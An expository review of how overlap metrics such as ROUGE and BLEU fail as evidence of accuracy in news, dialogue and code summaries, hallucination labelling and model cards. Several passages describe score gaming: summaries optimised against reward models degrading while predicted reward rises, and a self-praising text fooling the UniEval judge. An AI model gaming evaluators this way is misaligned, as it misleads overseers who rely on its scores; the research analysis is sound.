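If the BBC scores are F1 values, as is usual, the threshold is below 5%. Negating "bought" gives "did not buy", and a news article is long enough that "did" or "not" will often appear in a suitable place. For the conversations, ROUGE-L started at 25.1, so the threshold was about 13%. The same kinds of error lowered that score to 24.1.

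Gabriel and colleagues also tested ROUGE on summaries in which a language model had made its own errors. A useful metric would have a clearly negative correlation with the level of error. Across 250 BBC summaries and 250 conversation summaries, ROUGE-L had correlations of 0.07 and 0.01, and ROUGE-3 did slightly better, at −0.12 and −0.09. The true correlations are probably further from zero, because the annotators agreed only moderately and one person labelled most of the summaries. Still, these results are no evidence that any version of ROUGE could find the faulty summaries.

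Negation gives a different result when the program compares summaries with references. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, took one human summary of each of 100 news articles, damaged it in up to 18 ways, and scored each version against ten other human summaries. A metric failed a test if its score did not fall steadily as the damage increased. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed when the researchers cut words from the end of the summary or corrupted its punctuation, but passed when they negated sentences. An inserted "not" seldom matches anything in a reference summary, so it lowers the score a little, although it can raise ROUGE-L when the summary is compared with the article.

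The same inequality explains the failure on shortened summaries. The undamaged summaries had an average ROUGE-L of 0.286, so cutting the end raises the score if fewer than about 14% of the removed words match. He and colleagues suspect that different people's summaries of an article are most alike at the beginning. If so, cutting the last sentences removes mostly unmatched words, which can raise the score even when the reader loses information they needed.

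A metric passes one of these tests if its score falls by any amount, which is a low bar. BLEU passed every translation test, although He and colleagues note that newer metrics agree better with human ratings of translations. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) uses a similar criterion, the percentage of summaries that score higher than their corrupted copies. ROUGE-1 scored 0% when the researchers shuffled the words, because it ignores word order. ROUGE-2 did best both on shuffled words and on words that a language model had replaced, ahead of BERTScore at 60%. As its formula implies, ROUGE-2 registers a changed word whether or not the change matters to an investor.

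In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of reference summaries of films, changing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L fell from 100 to 81.6 and BERTScore from 100 to 92.2. Their own metric, which has a language model check each fact against the script, fell from 95.4 to 40.8.

Those drops are not directly comparable, because the metrics use different scales. Even unrelated summaries had a BERTScore of about 80 in *GO FIGURE*, so a fall of eight points may be large for that metric. A better comparison is with summaries that a model wrote without seeing the references. On the same films, GPT-4o-mini's summaries had a ROUGE-L of 12.7, or 13.5 after three rounds of correcting facts. Summaries with an error in every sentence scored six times as high as these corrected summaries, whose wording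 differed from the references. No real system starts from the reference, so this comparison would not arise in practice, but it shows how much more ROUGE-L depends on wording than on facts.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a design that separates the effects of rephrasing and factual errors more cleanly. A language model first paraphrases a correct answer, then repeatedly replaces some of its facts with plausible false ones, producing four versions with increasing numbers of errors. Because even the correct version is worded differently from the original answer, researchers can measure each effect separately.

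### ROUGE as the test of truth: *The Illusion of Progress*

Some researchers use an overlap score to decide which answers count as true. A hallucination detector is a program that estimates whether a language model's answer is wrong without having the correct answer. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong, and reading thousands of them takes a lot of work. Many instead compute ROUGE-L between each answer and a short reference answer, and label everything below a cut-off as a hallucination.

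*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests this practice on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using about 11,600 questions from three collections. It uses a ROUGE-L F1 cut-off of 0.3, taken from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. According to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), Farquhar and colleagues applied 0.3 to a different overlap score, and most papers that used ROUGE-L applied 0.5.

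Three people labelled each of 200 Mistral answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal, with refusals counted as incorrect. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.799, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers compared the consensus with labels from ROUGE-L and from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference answer and Mistral's answer. The last three rows of the table are the published results. The counts above them are not in the paper, but they reproduce its figures exactly if "agreement" there also means Cohen's kappa.

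| | ROUGE-L below 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled wrong | 167 | 91 |
| Of these, wrong according to people | 67 | 67 |
| Of these, correct according to people | 100 | 24 |
| Wrong answers missed | 3 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement with people | 0.142 | 0.723 |

Both methods found 67 of the 70 wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 correct ones. The paper's discussion wrongly states that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, whereas its own table and abstract report high recall and low precision.

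The researchers also deliberately included answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the precision of 0.401 is not an estimate for ordinary answers. Not all 200 answers can be such conflicts, although an appendix describes the sample that way. ROUGE-L was right on 97 answers and the judge on 173, and those numbers would add up to 200 if every answer were a conflict. The counts imply between 76 and 130 conflicts. The judge was right in at least 79% of them, however many there were, so the sampling does not overturn the conclusion that the judge was closer to human opinion.

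### Why correct answers failed

Length explains most of the false alarms. If a correct answer of n words contains all m words of the model answer in order, F1 is 2m/(m + n), which falls below the 0.3 threshold once n is more than about 5.7 times m. When the model answer is a single word, any reply of six or more words counts as a hallucination. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the model answer was "1813". The reply gave the author and the year in a 12-word sentence, so it scored 2/13, or 0.15. On another question, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scored 0.5 against the model answer "24 episodes" and passed.

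Mistral tended to write full sentences even when told to be brief. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, 7.8% of Mistral's answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under the judge. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% under ROUGE-L and 35.8% under the judge. Most of the apparent gain in accuracy under ROUGE-L therefore came from the change in format.

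These labels distorted the ranking of the detectors. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows results on NQ-Open without example answers in the prompt. Perplexity is based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, semantic entropy is based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and eRank is based on the model's internal activity.

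| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

For both models, the best detector was a word count when ROUGE-L provided the labels and semantic entropy when the judge did. The researchers adapted eRank as a new detector themselves and describe it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop methods.

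The abstract reports performance drops of "up to 45.9%". That figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers, where the AUROC fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the drop by the lower value; as a share of the original value, it is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Perplexity's apparent advantage over chance shrank by about three quarters. This drop was among the largest in the study. On Llama's answers, perplexity and semantic entropy each scored about the same with either set of labels, averaged over the three collections.

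Random labelling errors could not have made the detectors look this good. If the judge's labels are correct and every answer ROUGE-L accepted was right, then about 34% of the Mistral answers it rejected were right too. If those errors were unrelated to the detector, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5, or 0.83. Perplexity, eRank and the word count all exceeded that, so they must have shared a bias with the labels. Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors unrelated to a detector move its score towards 0.5, while a bias common to both can raise or lower the score and change the ranking.

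The researchers also tested length directly by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no facts but lowers ROUGE-L F1. After four repetitions, even an exact copy of the reference answer scores only 0.33. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, and also rose on the other two collections. The paper presents this as manipulation of ROUGE scores, but the increase is in the apparent accuracy of a detector it does not name. Two of the three starting AUROC values match those for perplexity in the main results, but the SQuAD value is 0.842 in this experiment, compared with 0.516 for perplexity.

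Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length carries some information about correctness. When the prompt included examples and the judge supplied the labels, the average length of Mistral's answers to a question had an AUROC of 0.713, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy. A detector that only slightly outperforms length adds little information about whether an answer is correct, whichever labels are used.

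Santilli and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different set of 450 answers, each labelled by four people. LLM judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which accepts an answer if it contains the whole reference answer. Extra words do not lower recall, so this method removes the length problem, though a model could exploit it by listing several answers. ROUGE-L F1 was very sensitive to the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between tasks.

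Much of the error came from the cut-off and from using F1 on answers of very different lengths. *The Illusion of Progress* contains evidence that the raw ROUGE score was informative. When ROUGE was used to rank answers without a fixed cut-off, it separated those the judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore and 0.62 and 0.68 for BLEU. For short factual answers, word overlap with the reference answer is decent evidence that an answer is correct.

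### Selecting and training for a high score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to raise a text-overlap score and asked people about the resulting summaries. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, which served as the reference. People compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer.

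To compare ROUGE with their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues had one model write up to 2,048 summaries of the same post. They picked the summary with the highest score from ROUGE or from a reward model, and asked people how it compared with the reference. Selecting by ROUGE helped at first, but the benefit peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models, and choosing from even more summaries made the results worse. This experiment tested selection among finished summaries, not training. For training, they cite earlier work by Böhm and colleagues, in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on a reward learned from human ratings to those from a model trained on ROUGE.

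ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs written by a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. On pairs written by a model trained on human preferences, it matched about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched 62% of the time. People preferred the summaries from the preference-trained models, although these had slightly lower ROUGE scores than those from the imitation-trained models.

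Reward models had the same problem, but later. When the researchers trained hard against an early version, people's opinion of the summaries eventually fell while the predicted reward kept rising. Some of the models' scores were also odd. On posts about embarrassing incidents, the smaller model scored the reference summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to the end. In this study, both kinds of score stopped tracking human judgement when optimised hard enough, but the one trained on human judgements allowed more improvement first.

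BLEU did much better in a more recent experiment. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested it on 889 chatbot requests for which users had chosen between two replies, scoring each reply against answers from strong language models. With five of these reference answers per request, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer reply. With a single reference from a very weak model, the figure for BLEU was only 60.9%.

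Chang and colleagues then trained three small models to raise their BLEU scores on 5,000 difficult requests, mostly for writing. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tests of instruction following from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a reward model raised it to 45.9, and training with random rewards raised it to 35.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, training with BLEU worked slightly better than training with the reward model. Human evaluators rated outputs from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained models about equally good, and the researchers report that the BLEU-trained models were more factually grounded.

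This is strong evidence that optimising an overlap score doesn't always ruin a text. The quality of the references probably explains much of the difference. A text with the highest possible ROUGE score is a copy of the reference, so optimisation can't make a text better than its reference. In the OpenAI study, the references were the Reddit posters' own summaries, and people preferred a small preference-trained model's summaries to them 61% of the time, so there was little to gain from imitating them. The references in *BLEUBERI* were strong models' answers, which were much better than what the small models could write. The optimisation in *BLEUBERI* was also lighter, with one pass through the data, whereas ROUGE gave its worst results after heavy selection. Even with good references, *BLEUBERI*'s method was weak where wording varies freely, as in mathematics, where equivalent expressions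 can look quite different.

### When the writer knows the score

A writer who knows which score a reader will apply can raise it without learning anything more about the subject. Suppose an engineer's accident summary has a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 against a colleague's. By the ROUGE-L inequality, adding a passage raises the score if more than 15% of the passage's words extend the match, which stock phrases about procedures and follow-up can easily do. Deleting a passage raises the score if fewer than 15% of its words contribute to the match, so cutting an unexpected detail that the colleague left out, such as a second valve that also stuck, would probably raise it. These changes would make the summary less useful, even if every sentence in it were true.

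This can happen without anyone intending it. In the OpenAI experiment, the model that wrote the summaries had no information about ROUGE, and picking the highest scorer was enough. A company that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best ROUGE-L score is also selecting for the score, though much more weakly. The score it reports is partly a result of that search, so it is weaker evidence of quality than the same score from a single attempt. To test for this, people can rate the selected texts and a random sample of the rejected ones.

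When a language model scores summaries in place of an overlap measure, a writer can inflate the score in different ways. He et al. tested UniEval, a metric that asks a trained model questions such as whether a summary is coherent. They submitted a text that consisted only of the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. UniEval gave it 0.905, more than the 0.864 it gave summaries written by people. ROUGE-L gave it 0.126, compared with 0.286 for the human summaries, and He et al. suggest using such low scores to detect these tricks. Overlap scores are thus better at detecting an off-topic text than at finding one false sentence in a relevant summary.

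## Studies of code summaries

A code summary is usually a sentence or short paragraph about a single function (called a method in Java). Programmers can read a good summary instead of the function itself, so an error in the summary can lead to a bug. Faithfulness should be easier to judge for code than for news, because anyone who knows the programming language can check the summary against the code. Most researchers have instead compared generated summaries with the comments that developers left beside the code, which are easy to collect because public repositories contain millions of them.

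### The comment as a reference

*Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to distrust the comments developers write for their colleagues as reference summaries. A comment may be poor, or out of date because developers often change code without updating the comment. Even a good comment is only one of many correct descriptions. Translation test sets often include several checked references, but a code summary normally has one unchecked reference. The paper also cites a finding by Gros and colleagues that similar sentences tend to have similar translations, while similar functions can have completely different comments.

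*A Topic Guided Pointer-Generator Model for Generating Natural Language Code Summaries* (2021) describes a small study in which ten master's students rated summaries of 50 methods. The methods' comments tended to explain why the code existed, while the machine summaries described its internal processing. A correct summary of what code does can therefore share almost no words with a comment about its purpose.

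*A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) includes two machine summaries whose BLEU scores do not match their quality. One describes a method that copies every field of one object into another. The method's comment reads "begin UML doc", though nothing in the code mentions UML, a notation for software diagrams. The machine summary, "copy the contents of this entry into another", is correct but has a BLEU score of 0 against that comment. The other describes a method that sorts part of a list into ascending order. The machine summary, "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the", omits both the range and the direction, but its score of 0.06 was in the top half of about two million summaries.

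Programmers do not always find other developers' comments useful. In *Correlating Automated and Human Evaluation of Code Documentation Generation Quality*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,200 ratings of developers' comments and 1,200 ratings of their commit messages, the short notes that explain a change to the code. About 7% of the comment ratings and 18% of the commit message ratings were 1 or 2 out of 5 for usefulness.

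### Similar to the comment or true of the code

In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), Haque, Eberhart and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters. They hired 30 professional Java programmers and showed them 210 methods. For each method, half the programmers first saw the developer's comment and half first saw a summary by a neural network. Each programmer rated that text's accuracy, completeness and conciseness, then saw the other text and rated how similar the two were. The table gives Spearman correlations between these ratings and several metrics, calculated on single summaries. SentenceBERT represents each sentence as a vector. The last row treats the programmers' similarity ratings as a metric.

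| Measure | Similarity to the comment | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Programmers' similarity ratings | – | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

ROUGE-L measured the similarity of two texts well, as its formula is meant to. Its correlation with accuracy was much lower, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.37. This means the summary with the higher ROUGE-L score was the more accurate of the two in about 68% of pairs, ignoring ties.

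A better similarity metric would not help much. As the last row shows, a program that reproduced the programmers' similarity ratings exactly would have a correlation of only 0.55 with accuracy, and ROUGE-L already reaches 0.51. The limit comes from comparing the summary with a comment instead of with the code. Noise is probably not the main reason, since each accuracy figure is an average over about 15 programmers. Haque and colleagues recommend SentenceBERT for single summaries, and it does improve on BLEU, but most of the gap between similarity and accuracy remains.

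The researchers attribute the gap to the quality of the comments, which the programmers apparently considered more complete than the machine summaries but less accurate. Asked whether the summary was accurate, on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"), the programmers gave comments an average of 3.05 and machine summaries 2.64. In one example, the machine summary was "build a query from the given string", which mostly rephrases the method's name. The developer's comment, "build the query string for a spatial query using spatial solr plugin syntax", is more informative, but the programmers rated it less accurate.

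This surprising result needs confirmation, because it would mean that professional programmers, on average, disagreed that developers' own comments were accurate. The averages would also make sense if the scale were reversed, with 4 meaning "strongly agree". The comments would then be more accurate and less likely to lack important information, which would fit the strong correlation (0.87) between the accuracy and completeness ratings.

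### Ranking the systems

Researchers mostly use overlap scores to argue that a new system is better than an old one, often based on a small gain. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) tested how large the gain must be before people notice it. They asked 226 people to rate 36 summaries of six Java methods for conciseness, fluency and content. Each method had its original comment and summaries from five systems, and the raters did not know which was which. Not everyone finished, but the study collected 6,253 evaluations.

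When two systems differed by less than two points on the 100-point scale, no metric reliably predicted which people would prefer. Between two and five points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, while BLEU calculated over the whole test set remained unreliable. METEOR gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word, and chrF counts shared runs of characters, so "deletes" gets most of the credit for matching "deleted". This tolerance probably matters more for code summaries than for longer texts, because a ten-word sentence has only seven four-word sequences, and changing one verb can break several of them.

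Hu and colleagues compared three systems that write comments and three that write commit messages. Their 24 raters, 15 professional developers and nine graduate students, scored 200 examples of each kind, with six raters per example. The human scores in the table are averages out of 5 and exclude raters who agreed poorly with the others. "Content" is the rating of how much of the important information a text includes.

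| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Content | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comments* | | | | |
| Re2Com | 21.1 | 36.2 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| Hybrid-DeepCom | 21.0 | 33.1 | 2.54 | 2.22 |
| Code2Seq | 15.6 | 30.8 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| *Commit messages* | | | | |
| NNGen | 16.4 | 27.2 | 2.61 | 2.30 |
| NMT | 14.2 | 23.7 | 2.46 | 2.15 |
| PtrGNCMsg | 12.3 | 24.5 | 2.71 | 2.46 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the metrics rank systems differently from people and cannot replace human evaluation. The results for commit messages support this, since the system with the lowest BLEU score had the highest ratings for content and usefulness. But its lead over NNGen in content was only 0.10 points, so the human ranking could easily change with other examples. For comments, ROUGE-L and BLEU both ranked the systems in the same order as the raters. BLEU's more serious failure there was understating the gap between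 the best two systems. It scored them 0.05 points apart, while the raters scored them 0.7 points apart on a five-point scale.

On single texts, METEOR had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at about 0.7, and BLEU had the lowest. The correlation between one rater and another was about 0.8. The metrics' correlations are higher than most of those for news summaries, but they depend partly on extremes. Many generated texts had overlap scores near the bottom of the scale, and a smaller group scored close to 1 because they almost repeated the reference. Among comments with middling usefulness ratings, the correlation with usefulness was only 0.07 for METEOR and 0.05 for BLEU. Any correlation shrinks within a narrow group, but the scores were still of almost no use for judging the comments whose value was least obvious. The researchers had also excluded two comments and 18 commit messages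 that the raters considered poor references, so correlations on unfiltered data would probably be somewhat lower.

### Several formulas called BLEU

Comparing scores between papers is even less reliable, because researchers who study code summaries use "BLEU" to mean different calculations. Shi, Wang and colleagues identified six variants in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021). Some average sentence scores, while others pool counts over the whole test set. The variants also differ in smoothing, the adjustment for zero counts.

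Smoothing has little effect on the score of a long text but a large effect on that of a short summary. The table applies three of the definitions, with the usual brevity penalty, to two cases. The first is the machine summary "build a query from the given string", which shares five words with the developer's comment but no pair of adjacent words. The second is any four-word summary that shares no words with a four-word comment.

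| Smoothing | "Build a query" summary | Four words, none shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 to matches and totals for runs of two or more words | 0.10 | 0 |
| Add 1 to matches and totals for all runs, including single words | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the bottom right cell, the four precisions are 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/120, and the fourth root of that gives a score of 0.30, or 30 on the 100-point scale. A Google guide reproduced by Shi and colleagues describes translations with BLEU scores of 30 to 40 as "understandable to good". Under this variant, a completely unrelated summary can reach that range if it is short enough. At 11 words, about the average length of a comment in Hu and colleagues' sample, the score would be 0.10, or 10 points. That is five times the two-point difference that Roy and colleagues found too small to trust.

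The original papers on five well-known systems reported BLEU scores from 19.6 to 44.1, but they used different BLEU variants and different data. Astattgru had a published score of 19.6 and Deepcom had 38.2, yet the paper that introduced Astattgru found it better than Deepcom. Some researchers nevertheless compared their own scores with ones copied from earlier papers. Shi and colleagues also found faults in common software packages for calculating BLEU, as Grusky did for ROUGE. Some versions could return BLEU scores above 100%, in some cases above 700%.

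To choose between the BLEU variants, Shi and colleagues asked five annotators with programming experience to rate 300 generated summaries from 0 to 4 for how close in meaning each was to the original comment. The annotators agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.93), and BLEU-DC, a sentence-level variant, agreed best with their ratings. This result helps researchers choose a formula for measuring resemblance to the original comment, but Haque and colleagues' data show how much resemblance can differ from accuracy.

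### Testing what readers understand

These studies all ask people for opinions, whereas Stapleton and colleagues tested whether a summary helped people understand the code. Their 45 participants were mostly undergraduates, with some graduate students and professional developers. Each participant received ten Java methods from a set of 50. The researchers randomly assigned each method either its original comment or a summary from a neural network that was among the best at the time.

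For each method, participants answered three open questions, such as what would happen if a certain value changed or when a program would call the method. Four graders marked the answers from 1 to 5, using a separate marking scheme for each question. After the researchers discarded incomplete and irrelevant answers, 1,100 remained.

Participants with human-written comments scored 3.52 on average, and those with machine summaries scored 3.40. The two groups took about the same time. The difference in scores is small but statistically significant (p = 0.029), though the test appears to treat all the answers as independent, even though each person gave up to 30. Participants could also see the code, so they could work around a bad summary, and the difference might have been larger without it.

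The participants could not tell which summaries had helped them. They rated the comments and the machine summaries about equally, and the correlation between their ratings and the quality of their answers was −0.02. This is the best argument for testing comprehension instead of collecting ratings. A reader misled by a summary has no reason to rate it low, but the mistake will show in their answers. In measurement theory, the answers are evidence of criterion validity, because the purpose of a summary is to help readers understand the code.

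BLEU and ROUGE predicted the correctness of the answers only slightly better than the participants' opinions did. Across the machine summaries, the correlation with correctness was 0.15 for ROUGE and 0.14 for BLEU. The paper's abstract reports "no correlation", while its results section calls both correlations very weak but significant (p < 0.001).

The small p-values are consistent with a calculation over all 564 answers about machine summaries, but there were only 50 summaries, each with a single score. With 50 independent points, a correlation would need to be about 0.28 to be significant, so the data neither establish that the scores have any predictive value nor rule out a moderate relationship. A single answer depends heavily on the person and the question, and this noise lowers the correlation of any metric. The methods also differed in difficulty. If simple methods tend to have both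 predictable comments and easy questions, ROUGE could correlate with correct answers without measuring how helpful a summary is. A better test would give several machine summaries of the same method to different people and compare their answers.

Participants also used the summaries to write a missing method in a Java class for a common data structure, such as a graph or a binary tree. An automatic test suite checked their code. The researchers report no significant results from this task, but one observation suggests what made a summary useful. The graph class stored its connections in a table called an adjacency matrix. The machine summaries did not mention it, an omission that an overlap score would count like any other missing words. Among participants writing a method to find unvisited neighbours, 75% of those with human-written summaries used the matrix, compared with 20% of those with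 machine summaries. These groups must have been small, since 45 people were divided among three classes and several methods.

### Scores that use the code

Since comparison with the comment sets a limit, an obvious remedy is to compare the summary with the code. Mastropaolo and colleagues built a metric called SIDE that does this without a reference. They took a language model that represents texts as vectors and trained it on Java methods, each with a suitable and an unsuitable summary. In its usual form, this kind of training minimises

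$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(c, s^{+}) - d(c, s^{-}) + m\big)$$

where c is the code, s<sup>+</sup> the suitable summary, s<sup>−</sup> the unsuitable one, d the distance between two vectors, and m a margin. The loss is zero once the suitable summary is closer to the code than the unsuitable one by at least m. After training, the model gives any pair of code and summary a score between −1 and 1.

Mastropaolo and colleagues tested SIDE on the ratings that Roy and colleagues had collected. SIDE correlated with human judgement more strongly than any other metric they tried. It also captured something that the reference-based metrics missed, so combining the two kinds worked better than using either alone. A much simpler measure, the share of words in the summary that resemble words in the code, did less well than SIDE.

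This is good evidence that the code contains information about quality that the comment lacks. But SIDE's ability to detect errors depends on its training examples. The examples of suitable summaries come from developers' comments and share their faults. If most of the unsuitable examples describe entirely different code, the model can succeed by recognising the topic, and it may then accept a summary that names the right objects but reverses the condition.

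*Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* proposes the more direct method of showing a large language model the code and the summary and asking it for a rating. The researchers measured how well these ratings correlated with human scores for overall quality and for similarity to the comment. They also tested a version that does not use the comment, for cases where no good one exists. That version could rate the comments themselves and find bad documentation in existing code, which no reference-based score can do.

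Neither method has made the older studies obsolete. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a systematic review of summaries written by prompted language models, cites the evaluations by Roy, Haque and Mastropaolo. But people in those evaluations rated short sentences written by systems much weaker than current models. Current models make fewer gross errors, so the correlations between metric scores and human ratings would probably be lower for them.

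### What a score would show about an access check

Errors in a summary matter most when someone relies on it to decide whether code is safe. Here is a constructed example, a function that decides who may delete a document:

```java
boolean canDelete(User user, Document doc) {
    return doc.owner.equals(user) || user.isAdmin();
}
```

The two vertical bars mean "or", so the function lets the document's owner or any administrator delete it. Suppose the administrator check was added later and the developer's comment still reads "Returns true only if the user owns the document." The table shows how three possible summaries score against that comment.

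| Summary | True of the code? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns true only if the user owns the document. | No | 1.00 |
| Returns false only if the user owns the document. | No | 0.89 |
| Returns true if the user owns the document or is an administrator. | Yes | 0.76 |

The true summary scores lowest. It loses credit for mentioning administrators, which a security reviewer needs to know about, especially if someone added that permission by mistake or in bad faith. The summary that repeats what the developer once intended scores highest. When a summary of a news article matches its reference perfectly, it is as reliable as that reference, which someone wrote from the article itself. A code comment used as a reference, however, may describe a version of the code that no longer exists.

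Reversals like the one in the second row occur in real output. In Hu and colleagues' study, a developer had switched off a cache (a store of files kept for reuse). The correct message was "disable travis cache", but a system wrote "add cache to Travis build". The raters gave it a low score for usefulness because of this one error, and several told the researchers that a single wrong keyword was enough to make a message useless.

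A high overlap score for a summary of an access check therefore shows that the summary resembles the comment. That is useful only if someone has recently checked the comment against the code, and even then a summary that reverses the condition can score 0.89. A low score may only reflect different wording, but it may also mean that the comment is out of date, so it is a reason to read the function. In this example, three calls to the function would show which summary is right: one as the document's owner, one as an administrator who does not own it, and one as a user who is neither.

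## Model cards and safety cases: scores offered as evidence of quality

Few readers can repeat the training runs and tests that model cards and safety cases describe, so these documents are harder to check than a code summary, which a reader can test by running the function. Researchers have begun to write model cards and safety cases with language models, and several papers offer an overlap score, or a similarity score computed from vectors, as evidence that the generated text is accurate or close to an expert's work.

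### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation of their training and testing process and evaluation results. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations document the test sets and metrics they use.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how safety cases are reviewed. The developer prepares and reviews the case, and a certification authority then accepts it if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence. Standards such as ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, promote safety cases, as does the US Food and Drug Administration.

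Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, provides a template for model cards but lets developers decide what to report. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, examined 2,495 human-written cards and found that only 30.5% mentioned weaknesses or limitations and 15.2% mentioned bias. Cards with these omissions make poor references for overlap scoring, because a generated card that includes a correct limitations section loses precision when the human-written card has none.

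The studies below describe researchers using overlap scores in their papers to show that their own generators work. None describes a regulator or certifier accepting a document because of its score.

### Nearly equal scores, unequal answers

An early attempt to automate model cards treated the task as answering questions. In *Unlocking Model Insights*, Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023) wrote 20 questions about a model, on topics such as its architecture, training data and biases. Students extracted the answers for 25 language models from the papers that introduced them, and a more experienced student corrected the results. Four language models then answered the same questions. An expert labelled 100 of each system's answers, covering five of the 25 models.

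| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Completely correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.023 | 0.205 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Galactica 1.3B | 0.007 | 0.156 | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Galactica 125M | 0.008 | 0.142 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

ROUGE-L ranked the four systems in the same order as the expert did, but the gaps between its scores were very different from the gaps in the expert's ratings. ChatGPT and LLaMA scored within 0.01 of each other, although 68% of ChatGPT's answers were at least partly correct and only 17% of LLaMA's were. A reader who saw only the ROUGE-L scores would reasonably conclude that the two systems performed about equally well.

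The BLEU scores are misleading in a different way. A quarter of ChatGPT's answers were completely correct, even though a score of 0.023 suggests that the answers were almost worthless. The reference answers could run to several paragraphs, and even two good descriptions of the same training setup rarely share four-word phrases, so a BLEU score near zero is weak evidence about whether an answer is right.

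Singh and colleagues warn that an answer can name the wrong dataset and still score highly. For example, LLaMA generated the answer that the translation model mBART had achieved the best accuracy on the WMT-14 test set. The mBART paper used the 2016 to 2019 editions of that test, not the 2014 one. The expert marked the answer incorrect, but its BERTScore against the reference was 0.795, well above the average of 0.57 for ChatGPT's answers.

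### CardGen: overlap under the name of factual consistency

Liu and colleagues went further and generated whole cards from documents. Their system, CardGen, fills in a template of 31 questions. For each question, a language model predicts which sections of the paper and code documentation for the model being described are relevant, and drafts a provisional answer. CardGen uses this draft to find 12 passages with similar content, and the language model writes the final answer from them. The researchers ran CardGen with seven different language models.

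To measure factual consistency, which they describe as how far the retrieved passages support the generated answer, they computed ROUGE-L between the two, alongside three metrics based on language models. ROUGE-L measures only shared wording, so a high score doesn't establish that the passages support the answer.

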